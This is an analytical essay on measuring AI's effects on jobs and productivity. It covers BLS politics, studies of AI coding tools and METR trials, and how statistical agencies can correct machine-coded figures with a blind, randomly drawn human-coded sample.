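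BLS could study AI's effect on jobs without relying on managers to explain changes in employment. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a Senate hearing at which Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, suggested linking firms' survey answers about AI use to their actual hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not, although the comparison would be imperfect because growing firms may adopt AI sooner. Palagashvili also wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file, to show which jobs were disappearing.

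The hearing concerned a third bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which combines new survey questions with voluntary data sharing and would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. BLS may not need a new law to add the questions. *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*, in the Hampton Roads Messenger, reports that nine senators urged the agencies to add AI questions to existing surveys, including the monthly survey of job openings, hires and layoffs.

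### Political pressure and the evidence of distortion

The government has its own interest in the results. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the data. Economists across the political spectrum warned that political interference could damage confidence in the figures. A year later, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, as commissioner. Matsumoto told senators the public needed to know that the agency based its decisions on science rather than politics.

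Sonderling has already told Axios that there would be "more augmentation in jobs" and that AI would create new ones. In July he told senators that he wanted to use education, based partly on information from the companies that design AI, to end workers' and students' fear of losing out to it. His department is therefore trying to calm people about AI while it measures how many jobs AI eliminates. The companies supplying the data also benefit if the number is small.

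Politicians can also want a high count of jobs lost to AI. When the mandatory bill was introduced, Senator Mark Warner's office (2025) quoted Hawley as saying that AI was already replacing American workers and that experts thought it could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. His bill does, however, ask about hiring and retraining as well as layoffs.

These conflicts of interest do not show that anyone has distorted a figure. McEntarfer's dismissal came after BLS published the jobs report, so it cannot have changed that report. It could make later commissioners more reluctant to publish bad news, but there is no evidence that it has. The large downward revision to job growth after the 2024 election, which Sonderling himself complained about, is not evidence of manipulation either. BLS revises its job figures when fuller records arrive, and a large revision means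 the first estimate was inaccurate.

Sonderling's expectation may also be right. Palagashvili told the Senate hearing that early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI, and that the data on young workers in exposed fields were more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs. A low figure from the hub would therefore not be suspicious in itself.

Evidence of distortion would have to be more specific. For example, the hub might report almost no job losses in call centres while a random sample of payroll records from the same employers showed large losses, or emails might show that officials had dropped a company's data after seeing the result. The department could make such interference easier to detect by announcing in advance which companies will report, which figures they will supply and when it will publish them. If a company then stopped reporting in the quarter when it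 cut jobs, outsiders would at least know that its figures were missing.

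## Measuring AI's effect on productivity with AI-assisted data

The Labor Department promised that its hub would cover productivity, among other topics. BLS already publishes an official productivity figure every quarter, but the figure does not separate out AI's contribution to growth, which economists disagree about.

### Output divided by hours

Labour productivity is the amount workers produce per hour, after removing the effect of changing prices:

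labour productivity = (value of output / price index) / hours worked

If a bakery's sales rise by 5 percent, its prices by 2 percent and its staff's hours by 1 percent, its productivity rises by about 2 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does this calculation for all nonfarm businesses combined. The figures below come from its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and, for the yearly changes in output and hours, Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

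| Period | Output | Hours | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026, first estimate | +1.7% | +0.3% | +1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | +3.7% | +0.1% | +3.6% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | +2.3% | +0.2% | +2.1% |

The quarterly figures are annual rates, so productivity actually rose by about 0.9 percent during the third quarter.

An error in either output or hours causes an error in measured productivity. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours for six quarters in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, so measured productivity rose. In November, it raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent because output had grown faster than it first estimated.

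### Free services, purchased AI and misplaced firms

The Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* points out that when a company gives a service away, statisticians count its engineers' hours but no output, which lowers measured productivity. The institute, a free-market think tank, suspects that some or much of AI's benefit is missing from the statistics for this reason, but gives no estimate. The argument is strongest for use at home. If someone plans a holiday with a free chatbot, the benefit doesn't appear in GDP. But if an accountant uses the same chatbot to finish more tax returns, the firm sells those returns and they count as output.

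Products that improve quickly are hard to account for in a price index. Suppose a software company adds AI features and raises its price by 10 percent. If the features make the product 10 percent better, real output has risen, but a statistician who treats the whole increase as inflation will record no growth. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of AI features. Somebody has to judge how much better the software is, because invoices don't record quality.

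AI services that a firm buys are an input, and leaving them out of a productivity measure exaggerates the gain. Suppose a design studio earns $1 million from 10,000 hours of work, or $100 an hour. It then buys $150,000 of AI services and earns the same amount from 8,000 hours. Revenue per hour rises by 25 percent, to $125. Subtracting the cost of the AI services leaves $850,000 as the studio's own contribution, or about $106 an hour, a rise of 6 percent.

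In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) estimated AI's effect indirectly, from data on industries' outputs and inputs, because US national accounts have no separate line for AI. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the results were less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

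Estimates by industry also depend on classifying each firm correctly, and agencies increasingly use autocoders for this. Suppose the software industry produces $500 million of output in 5 million hours, and a consulting firm with $50 million of output and 250,000 hours describes itself as an AI platform. If the firm is classified as software in the output data but as consulting in the hours data, software's productivity appears 10 percent higher. If it is classified as software in both, software's productivity appears about 5 percent higher. National productivity is unaffected either way, but a study comparing industries would find a spurious productivity gain in an industry where economists expect AI to raise productivity.

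### Two estimates of AI's contribution

One way to estimate AI's contribution is to compare productivity growth with its past trend. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson did this in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He combined strong GDP growth with a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs and estimated productivity growth in 2025 at around 2.7 percent, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. He sees this as a sign that companies are starting to benefit from their investment in AI. If AI caused the whole difference, it added 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025.

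The other method starts with individual tasks. According to Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, it requires knowing how many people use AI, how intensively they use it, and how much it raises output on the tasks where they do. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish report on an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, puts AI's share of US working hours at just under 6 percent and its contribution to productivity growth so far at about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. For example, if AI raised output by 5 percent in 6 percent of hours, output per hour in the whole economy would rise by 0.3 percent.

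The lower estimate has more evidence behind it. BLS now estimates that productivity grew 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, so growth slowed while businesses were reporting increasing AI use. The 2025 figure reduces Brynjolfsson's gap from 1.3 to 0.9 points. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also judge AI's effect on total productivity to be small so far, and they think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

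Comparing growth with its trend also credits AI with the effects of anything else unusual about the period. Mint's article mentions tighter immigration policy, which raised average productivity by reducing the number of workers in less productive industries such as farming and construction. Building data centres also raises GDP, but that is different from a gain from using AI. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that estimates of data-centre building's share of US growth in 2025 range from 92 percent to about zero, largely depending on how economists treat imported chips and other equipment.

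Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a San Francisco Fed measure of productivity growth that adjusts for how intensively workers and machines are used. It shows growth of 0.2 percent over a year, while the official figure for the last quarter of 2025 is 1.8 percent at an annual rate. The contrast is less sharp than it looks because the figures cover different periods.

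Adding up the time AI saves on individual tasks leaves out gains from other sources, such as new products. It also depends on a reliable estimate of how much time AI saves.

### One classifier on both sides of a regression

Economists could avoid some of these problems by comparing many firms and testing whether those that use more AI grow faster. Few firms publish how they use AI, so a researcher might have a language model read their websites and product descriptions and score their AI use. The researcher might then use the same model to judge how much each firm's products had improved, and adjust output for quality based on its answers. A company that rewrites its website to call an old product "AI-powered" could score higher on both AI use and product improvement.

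Let A be a firm's true AI adoption and u the error in measuring it, so that measured adoption is A + u. Let b be the true effect of adoption on output growth and e the error in measuring growth, so that measured growth is bA + e. If neither error depends on A, a regression of measured growth on measured adoption gives, on average,

estimate = [b var(A) + cov(u, e)] / [var(A) + var(u)]

Here var is the variance and cov is the covariance, which is positive when two errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose var(A) is 1, both errors have a variance of 0.25, and their correlation is 0.8. Their covariance is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2. If AI has no effect (b = 0), the estimate is 0.2/1.25, or 0.16.

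| True effect b | Estimate with unrelated errors | Estimate with errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

An estimate of 0.16 appears twice in the table. A researcher who gets it cannot tell from the regression whether AI has a modest effect that noisy data have made look smaller, or AI has no effect and the classifier made the same mistakes twice. A larger sample would make the false estimate more statistically significant. With 100 firms, it would typically be almost four standard errors from zero, and with 10,000 firms almost forty. Growth also varies for many reasons unrelated to AI, which would make the estimate less precise but would not move it towards zero.

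The errors could also be negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.8, a true effect of 0.2 would be estimated as zero. Measuring growth from payroll and sales records that the model had not processed would remove this problem, because cov(u, e) would then be close to zero. The estimate would still be 20 percent too small because of noise in measured adoption.

This risk follows from the algebra, and nobody appears to have documented it in a published productivity statistic. The nearest case is an experiment by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR gave GPT-5 shortened versions of 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its staff had worked with Claude Code. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time staff actually spent gave time-savings factors of between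 1.5 and 13, and people who ran more AI agents at once appeared to save more.

The number of agents and the estimated savings came from the same session records. METR found that GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user quit without complaining. Someone running several agents may well abandon more sessions, so part of the link between the number of agents and the savings could come from this error. METR does not claim the link is causal, and it treats the savings as a rough upper limit on the real gain in productivity. Its staff provided 34 estimates of their own as a check, and GPT-5's were higher in most cases.

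### When the classifier misses firms that use AI

A classifier can also distort a real effect even when the growth figures are accurate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 firms use AI. Productivity grows by an average of 3 percent at these firms and 1 percent at the rest, so the true difference is 2 percentage points. The classifier identifies only 200 of the 400 and labels the other 200 as non-users.

| Growth at the 200 firms it finds | Growth at the 200 firms it misses | Apparent difference |
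|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 1.5 points |
| 4% | 2% | 2.75 points |
| 2% | 4% | 0.25 points |

If the classifier misses firms at random, the difference shrinks by a quarter, because the missed firms raise average growth among the supposed non-users. The second row could arise if fast-growing firms advertise their use of AI on their websites, where the classifier will find it. The third could arise if the firms that gain most have built AI into their warehouses and never mention it. To correct the estimate, the researcher therefore has to know which users the classifier misses, as well as knowing that it misses half of them.

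### From lines of code to downloads

AI's effect on productivity should be easiest to see in software, where programmers leave detailed records of their work. But many of these records count activity that AI can produce by itself.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI by the time of the study could have been using it privately. Anything else that changed during the year could affect this comparison, so they ran the same test on coding tools without AI and checked that the two groups had shown similar trends before adoption.

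The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

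Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Commits that agents wrote themselves brought the increase in commits from 140 to 180 percent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

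Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort on everything else. Both start at 1, so Y is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, but an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent.

The researchers also looked at whether people used the resulting software. The number of new apps rose on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores but changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four sites. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

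Part of the data came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the AI tools in the study. Such an interest usually calls for caution, but the main finding is unflattering to the product. Ratings and downloads are better evidence than commits because an AI tool does not create them just by writing more code, although bots can fake both.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

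To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 percent by April 2026, well short of the doubling. Developers chose when to start, so the ones who expected to gain most may have started first. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, but the second was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

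A target gives people a reason to inflate the number, for example by splitting one change into several. This was probably not the main cause, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The study by He and colleagues also found more new features and bug fixes, but the researchers sorted changes partly by their titles, and AI tools write titles in a more uniform style than people do. AI could thus have affected both the work and how the study classified it. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and their main estimate does not use the categories.

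The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality, though a reversal happens only if someone notices the fault. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If the reviewing tool misses the same faults as the tool that wrote the code, those faults may stay in the product. He and colleagues had no data on crashes or other failures that customers experienced, which would have been a better test of quality.

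Pull requests per developer also leave out what the company paid for AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, more than ten times as fast as the number of pull requests. As with the design studio, output per hour can rise a great deal while part of the gain goes to the AI supplier.

### Felt and timed speed

Many estimates of AI's effect rely on asking people how much time it saves them. Patria.cz's *Víkendář*, for example, summarises a survey by Federal Reserve economists in which company managers reported productivity gains of more than 2 percent in finance and highly skilled services. Workers rarely do the same job both with and without AI, so they have to imagine the comparison.

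METR tested such impressions with a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Yet the developers believed AI had sped them up, and their estimates of its effect on their time were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

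AI tools have changed since that result. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

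METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 10 percent on five of them and by 60 percent on the others. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial shows a saving of 10 percent instead of 35. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, found a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. This fits METR's explanation, because the missing tasks were mostly of that kind.

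METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected a difference because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive chart that takes minutes to make and matters little. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

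Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Seven people are too few to show how common such exaggeration is, but the check did not rely on the respondents' own impressions.

Timed trials remain the best way to test those impressions, but they are getting harder to run. METR is considering assigning developers fixed tasks so that they cannot withhold the ones where AI helps most. It would still have to pay people to work without AI, and each comparison requires more hours of unaided work as AI saves more time.

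## Checking machine output against an independent human-coded sample

METR checked GPT-5's estimates of time saved against 34 estimates by its own staff. A statistical agency can run a stronger check on any machine-coded figure. It draws a random sample of the records, has people code them without seeing the machine's answers, and uses the difference between the two sets of codes to correct the total. The agency can do this without trusting the model or understanding how it works.

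### Correcting a total

Suppose a model has coded 100,000 job descriptions and classified 12 percent of them as care assistant. The agency draws a random sample of 1,000 descriptions, and trained coders classify them.

| | Coders: care assistant | Coders: other job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: care assistant | 90 | 35 | 125 |
| Model: other job | 10 | 865 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

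In this sample, the model's share of care assistants is 12.5 percent and the coders' share is 10 percent. The model wrongly included 35 people (3.5 percent of the sample) and missed 10 (1 percent), so its share is 2.5 points too high. Subtracting 2.5 points from 12 percent gives a corrected figure of 9.5 percent.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, express this as a formula. With N records in all and n in the sample, it is

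estimate = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

where f is the model's answer for a record (1 for care assistant, 0 for anything else) and Y is the coders' answer. The first sum covers all the records and the second only the sample. The standard error is

√(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

which is 0.67 percentage points here. The coders' sample alone would give 10 percent, with a standard error of 0.95 points. The correction is more precise because the model and the coders agree on 955 of the 1,000 records, so the differences between their codes vary less than the codes do. Without the model, the agency would need to hand-code about 2,000 records for the same precision. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8.2 to 10.8 percent, which excludes the model's 12.

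The corrected figure is below the coders' 10 percent because the sample happened to contain slightly too many of the people the model calls care assistants. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts for this more cautiously:

estimate = coders' share + λ × (model's share of all records − model's share of the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives an estimate of 9.5 percent, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out. The best value depends on how closely the model's codes match the coders'. Here it is about 0.7, which gives 9.6 percent and lowers the standard error to 0.59. A poor model does essentially no harm when λ is set to its best value, but with λ fixed at 1, a model that disagreed with the coders on more than about a tenth of the records would make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone.

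Survey statisticians were using small, expensive samples to correct cheap measures of a whole population long before language models existed. Angelopoulos and colleagues identify their formula for an average as one of these methods, the difference estimator.

### Correcting a comparison

Researchers often compare groups, for example to find out whether care assistants are more common in one region than another. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression using machine labels that were 90 percent accurate. The estimates were biased, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

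Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, gives every record a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here g is a prediction based on the model's answer and other information about the record, R is 1 if people coded the record and 0 if they did not, and π is the probability that the agency picked it for coding. With 1,000 records sampled out of 100,000, π is 0.01, so each sampled record stands for 100. If g is simply the model's answer, a sampled person it wrongly called a care assistant gets 1 + 100 × (0 − 1), or −99, and a sampled care assistant it missed gets 100. These values are meaningless for one person, but the values for all the records add up to the right total, 12,000 − 3,500 + 1,000 = 9,500, which is again 9.5 percent of the records.

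The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values. Across 18 datasets, Egami and colleagues found low bias and intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. Dell and Rambachan describe similar corrections for regressions where a model supplied the explanatory variable or both variables. These corrections could remove the false link between AI use and growth that a single classifier can create, if people code both variables for the sampled firms.

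### Conclusions that depend on the model and prompt

Without a correction, a researcher's choice of model and prompt can decide the result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated labelling tasks from 21 published studies with many combinations of models and prompts. According to Messing's summary of the results in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), 31 percent of the hypotheses tested with leading models' labels led to wrong conclusions. Someone who chose the model and prompt deliberately could reverse the sign of 68 percent of the statistically significant effects.

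With any model and prompt allowed, a researcher could reach a wrong conclusion 96 percent of the time. Restricting the choice to top models lowered this only to 67 percent. In both cases, the researcher could also reach a correct conclusion at least 95 percent of the time, so they could often find support for either one.

Ordinary standard errors account for the chance that another sample of records would have given a different answer, but not for the chance that another model would have. Messing shows that this second source of error does not shrink as the number of records grows. In applications to safety ratings and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than those that also accounted for it.

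A human-coded sample removes most of this dependence because it corrects for each model's own errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found in three datasets that the choice of measure could flip the sign of a regression coefficient. Correcting with human-coded records made the results valid again but less precise. Combining several open models recovered much of the lost precision, so using more models can be worthwhile even though their agreement proves little.

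### Which records people should code

With a simple random sample, coders spend most of their time on easy records. In the example, the model is wrong about 28 percent of the people it codes as care assistants but only 1 percent of the rest. If the agency drew 500 records from each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 points. It would have to weight the results, because it would have checked 1 in 24 of the people coded as care assistants but only 1 in 176 of the others.

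The agency must know each record's probability of being selected for human coding, and none of these probabilities can be zero. The US Census Bureau's clerks see only cases below the confidence threshold, so the agency cannot use their codes to correct errors in the cases above it. Dell and Rambachan object to choosing records by keyword for the same reason. A model's errors probably depend on the words in the text, so its errors on records with the keyword may differ from its errors on the rest.

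The model also must not be trained on the sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the correction is valid only if the predictions are independent of the human-coded data. Suppose an agency trains its autocoder on the same 1,000 records that it uses for the check. The autocoder may reproduce every human code in the sample. Its measured error would then be zero, and the agency would not correct its total, however many mistakes the autocoder made on other records. Agencies with few new human codes will be tempted to do this. Egami and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the records into groups and predicting each group with a model trained on the others.

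### When coders see the machine's answer

The correction depends on coders not seeing the machine's answer. If they see it and accept half of its errors, they approve about half of the 35 records wrongly coded as care assistants and overlook half of the 10 care assistants the machine missed.

| What coders do | Coders' share in the sample | Corrected figure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work without seeing the machine's codes | 10% | 9.5% | 0.67 points |
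| Accept half of the machine's errors | 11.25% | 10.75% | 0.48 points |
| Accept all of its errors | 12.5% | 12% | 0.10 points |

When coders follow the machine, the check gets worse, but its standard error falls because they disagree with the machine less. The margin of error would be smallest if they approved everything, so it is not a good measure of how well the check works.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) designed an experiment to find out how a program's suggestions affect coders. Online workers with a good record in sorting tasks would each choose job titles for 24 fictional injury reports. A control group would see no suggestions. The rest would see them either before or after making a first choice, and BLS would describe the program as highly accurate to some and as still error-prone to others. To test whether people accept suggestions uncritically, BLS would make the displayed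 probabilities or ranks contradict the report in half of the cases, for example by rating "firefighter" as unlikely for someone who puts out fires.

BLS does not appear to have published the results. It made no firm prediction in its plan, since people might accept a suggestion to save effort or reject it because they distrust computers. BLS also left its own coders out of the study because there were too few of them and the study might have affected how they later viewed the tool.

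Research on other tasks suggests a real danger that coders will simply accept the machine's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) cites growing evidence that people anchor on AI suggestions, moving their own answers towards what they have been shown. It also cites research in which labelling software with AI suggestions increased agreement between people. An agency could mistake this agreement for better coding when people agreed only because they saw the same suggestion.

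Suggestions can still save time in everyday production. The Department of Labor's inventory of AI uses (2025) lists an autocoder that gives human coders up to two occupation codes with their probabilities. But the codes people choose with this help cannot also serve as an independent check.

Hiding the autocoder's answer from coders will not help if they ask a chatbot. If the chatbot shares errors with the autocoder, the effect is the same as showing coders the autocoder's suggestion. There appears to be no public figure for how many coders at statistical agencies use chatbots. On one online platform, 34 percent of paid survey participants used language models to answer open-ended questions, but writing an answer is different from choosing a code. An agency can reduce this risk by having its own staff code the sample on computers without access to such tools.

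### Small groups

A sample that is large enough for a national total can be far too small for individual occupations or regions. The US Census Bureau uses 570 occupation codes, so 1,000 records contain fewer than two people per occupation on average. If the agency in the example divides its sample among 50 regions, each gets 20 records, and the standard error for a region's share of care assistants is 4.7 points. Subtracting the national correction of 2.5 points in every region would give more precise estimates, but they could be wrong, because the model may make more mistakes where people use a local word for the job.

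Rare jobs need a different sample because a simple random one will include too few of them. Dell and Rambachan suggest measuring how close each text is in meaning to a description of the category and sampling a larger share of the closest texts. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 people have a new job. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about two of them. If a search finds 2,000 similar descriptions, including those of 180 of the 200 people, a random sample of 500 from that group will contain about 45. The agency still has to sample the other 98,000 to estimate how many cases the search missed. That estimate will be very rough, since one person with the job in a sample of 500 would represent 196 people.

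### New models and new data

A correction applies only to the model it was calculated for. Suppose the agency replaces its model, and the new one codes 10.2 percent of the same 100,000 records, and 10.5 percent of the sample, as care assistant. The occupation would seem to have shrunk by 15 percent in the uncorrected figures, but when each model's output is corrected separately, its share changes only from 9.5 to 9.7 percent, well within the margin of error. The agency can reuse its human codes for this comparison if it has kept them out of the new model's training. BLS changed the type of model that codes injuries in both 2018 and 2021, so a set of human codes kept for this purpose would be useful more than once.

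Human codes for old records cannot correct a model's figure for new ones. Suppose the true share of care assistants doubles to 20 percent while the model still misses one in ten of them and wrongly includes 3.9 percent of everyone else. The model's figure is then 21.1 percent. Subtracting last year's overestimate of 2.5 points gives 18.6 percent, which is too low because there are now more care assistants to miss and fewer other people to include by mistake. Dell and Rambachan give the same warning about human codes from another country or region, because a model may make different errors there.

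### When people disagree

The corrected figure estimates what the coders would have found if they had coded every record. If the coders are careless, the correction can make the figure less accurate. Suppose 10 percent of people are care assistants, but the coders miscode a random 5 percent of each group. They will find 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14 percent, which is further from the truth than the model's 12.5 percent. Dell and Rambachan prefer a small sample that experts code under close supervision, because no method can correct a model's arbitrary errors with data that contain arbitrary errors of their own.

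Oh estimates that two experts coding the same BLS injury report agree only about 70 percent of the time, and some researchers now question whether human codes should have priority. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how 13 language models, 165 online workers and the three researchers classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most about the texts that divided the researchers, and clearer instructions increased agreement.

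This is good evidence that ambiguous texts cause much of the disagreement, and a reason not to count every difference from a human code as the model's mistake. The human sample is still necessary. In the care assistant example, the model and the coders agree on 95.5 percent of the records, yet the model's count for the sample is a quarter too high. This can happen because the agreement rate doesn't show whether the mismatches go in the same direction, which affects the total.

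Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find unclear cases and improve the coding rules. An agency could give those cases a higher chance of selection, as long as it also samples cases on which the models agree, since the models may share the same error. Several people should code each sampled record separately and then settle their differences under a written rule. If 20 of the 1,000 records remain undecidable, the agency can publish two figures, one counting all 20 as care assistants and the other counting none. These figures would be 2 percentage points apart, and collecting more records would not narrow the gap.

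### What agencies have to do

The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation treats AI like any other statistical method. According to its *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026), agencies that use AI in official statistics should apply the existing Code of Practice. It is updating its guidance on statistical models to cover AI, with an emphasis on planning, transparency, quality assurance, human oversight and clear accountability.

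These requirements are sensible, but an agency could meet them without an independent check. A clerk who approves codes on a screen provides human oversight, yet in the example the figure could stay at 10.75 percent. The guidance would be stronger if it called for a random sample that includes high-confidence cases, coders who cannot see the machine's answers, and publication of the measured error. The regulator has time to add this. It found that AI use in UK official statistics is still limited and mostly confined to research, testing and administrative support, but also that nobody has a complete picture of that use.

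Limits on error rates are not enough either. The US Census Bureau accepts an error rate of up to 6 percent from its clerks and sets its autocoder's threshold to match. The model in the example is wrong on 4.5 percent of records, so it would pass. Its total would have been right if its errors had balanced, but 4.5 points off if they had all gone in one direction.

### The cost of a sample

A yes-or-no check can take little work. Dell and Rambachan think a couple of hundred careful human codes are often enough if the model is reasonably accurate. CDC's *AI and Workers' Comp* puts the speed of sorting injury claims by hand into three broad groups at 2.2 claims a minute, or less than eight hours for 1,000 claims.

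Detailed occupation codes take longer to assign. If three coders each spend three minutes on every record, 1,000 records take 150 hours. The Census Bureau's new autocoder saves clerks from coding about 500,000 cases a year, which would take 25,000 hours at the same speed, so the check would use less than 1 percent of the time saved. However, halving the standard error takes four times as many records.

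Online workers may not be much cheaper than research assistants. In Pew Research Center's *Crowdsourcing a video coding project* (2019), having five online workers code an advertisement cost about $0.60, compared with $0.56 for one research assistant. The online workers were much faster, and their combined answers were at least as reliable. Kopp (2019), in *Getting Started with Using Amazon Mechanical Turk to Label Data*, suggests using them to limit costs when an organisation's expert coders are too expensive or too busy, provided that it can share the data and control the quality. Agencies cannot share many confidential survey answers with online workers.

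### What a sample of records cannot fix

Human coders read the same text as the machine. If a translator who now corrects machine translations still writes "translates documents", the coder and the machine will both choose the old description of the job, and the difference between them will be zero. Dell and Rambachan distinguish quantities that a person can determine from the record alone from those that need outside information, such as a household's spending when the researcher has only a satellite image.

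Coders also cannot check answers from people who never responded to the survey. If care assistants on night shifts rarely respond, even a perfectly coded sample will contain too few of them.

Machine coding of AI companies' usage records is hard to check against an independent human-coded sample because outsiders cannot draw a random sample of private conversations. A company could arrange the check itself, but it would then control which records the human coders saw. For an independent check, a statistical agency would need the right to choose the sample from the company's complete logs, with safeguards for users' privacy.
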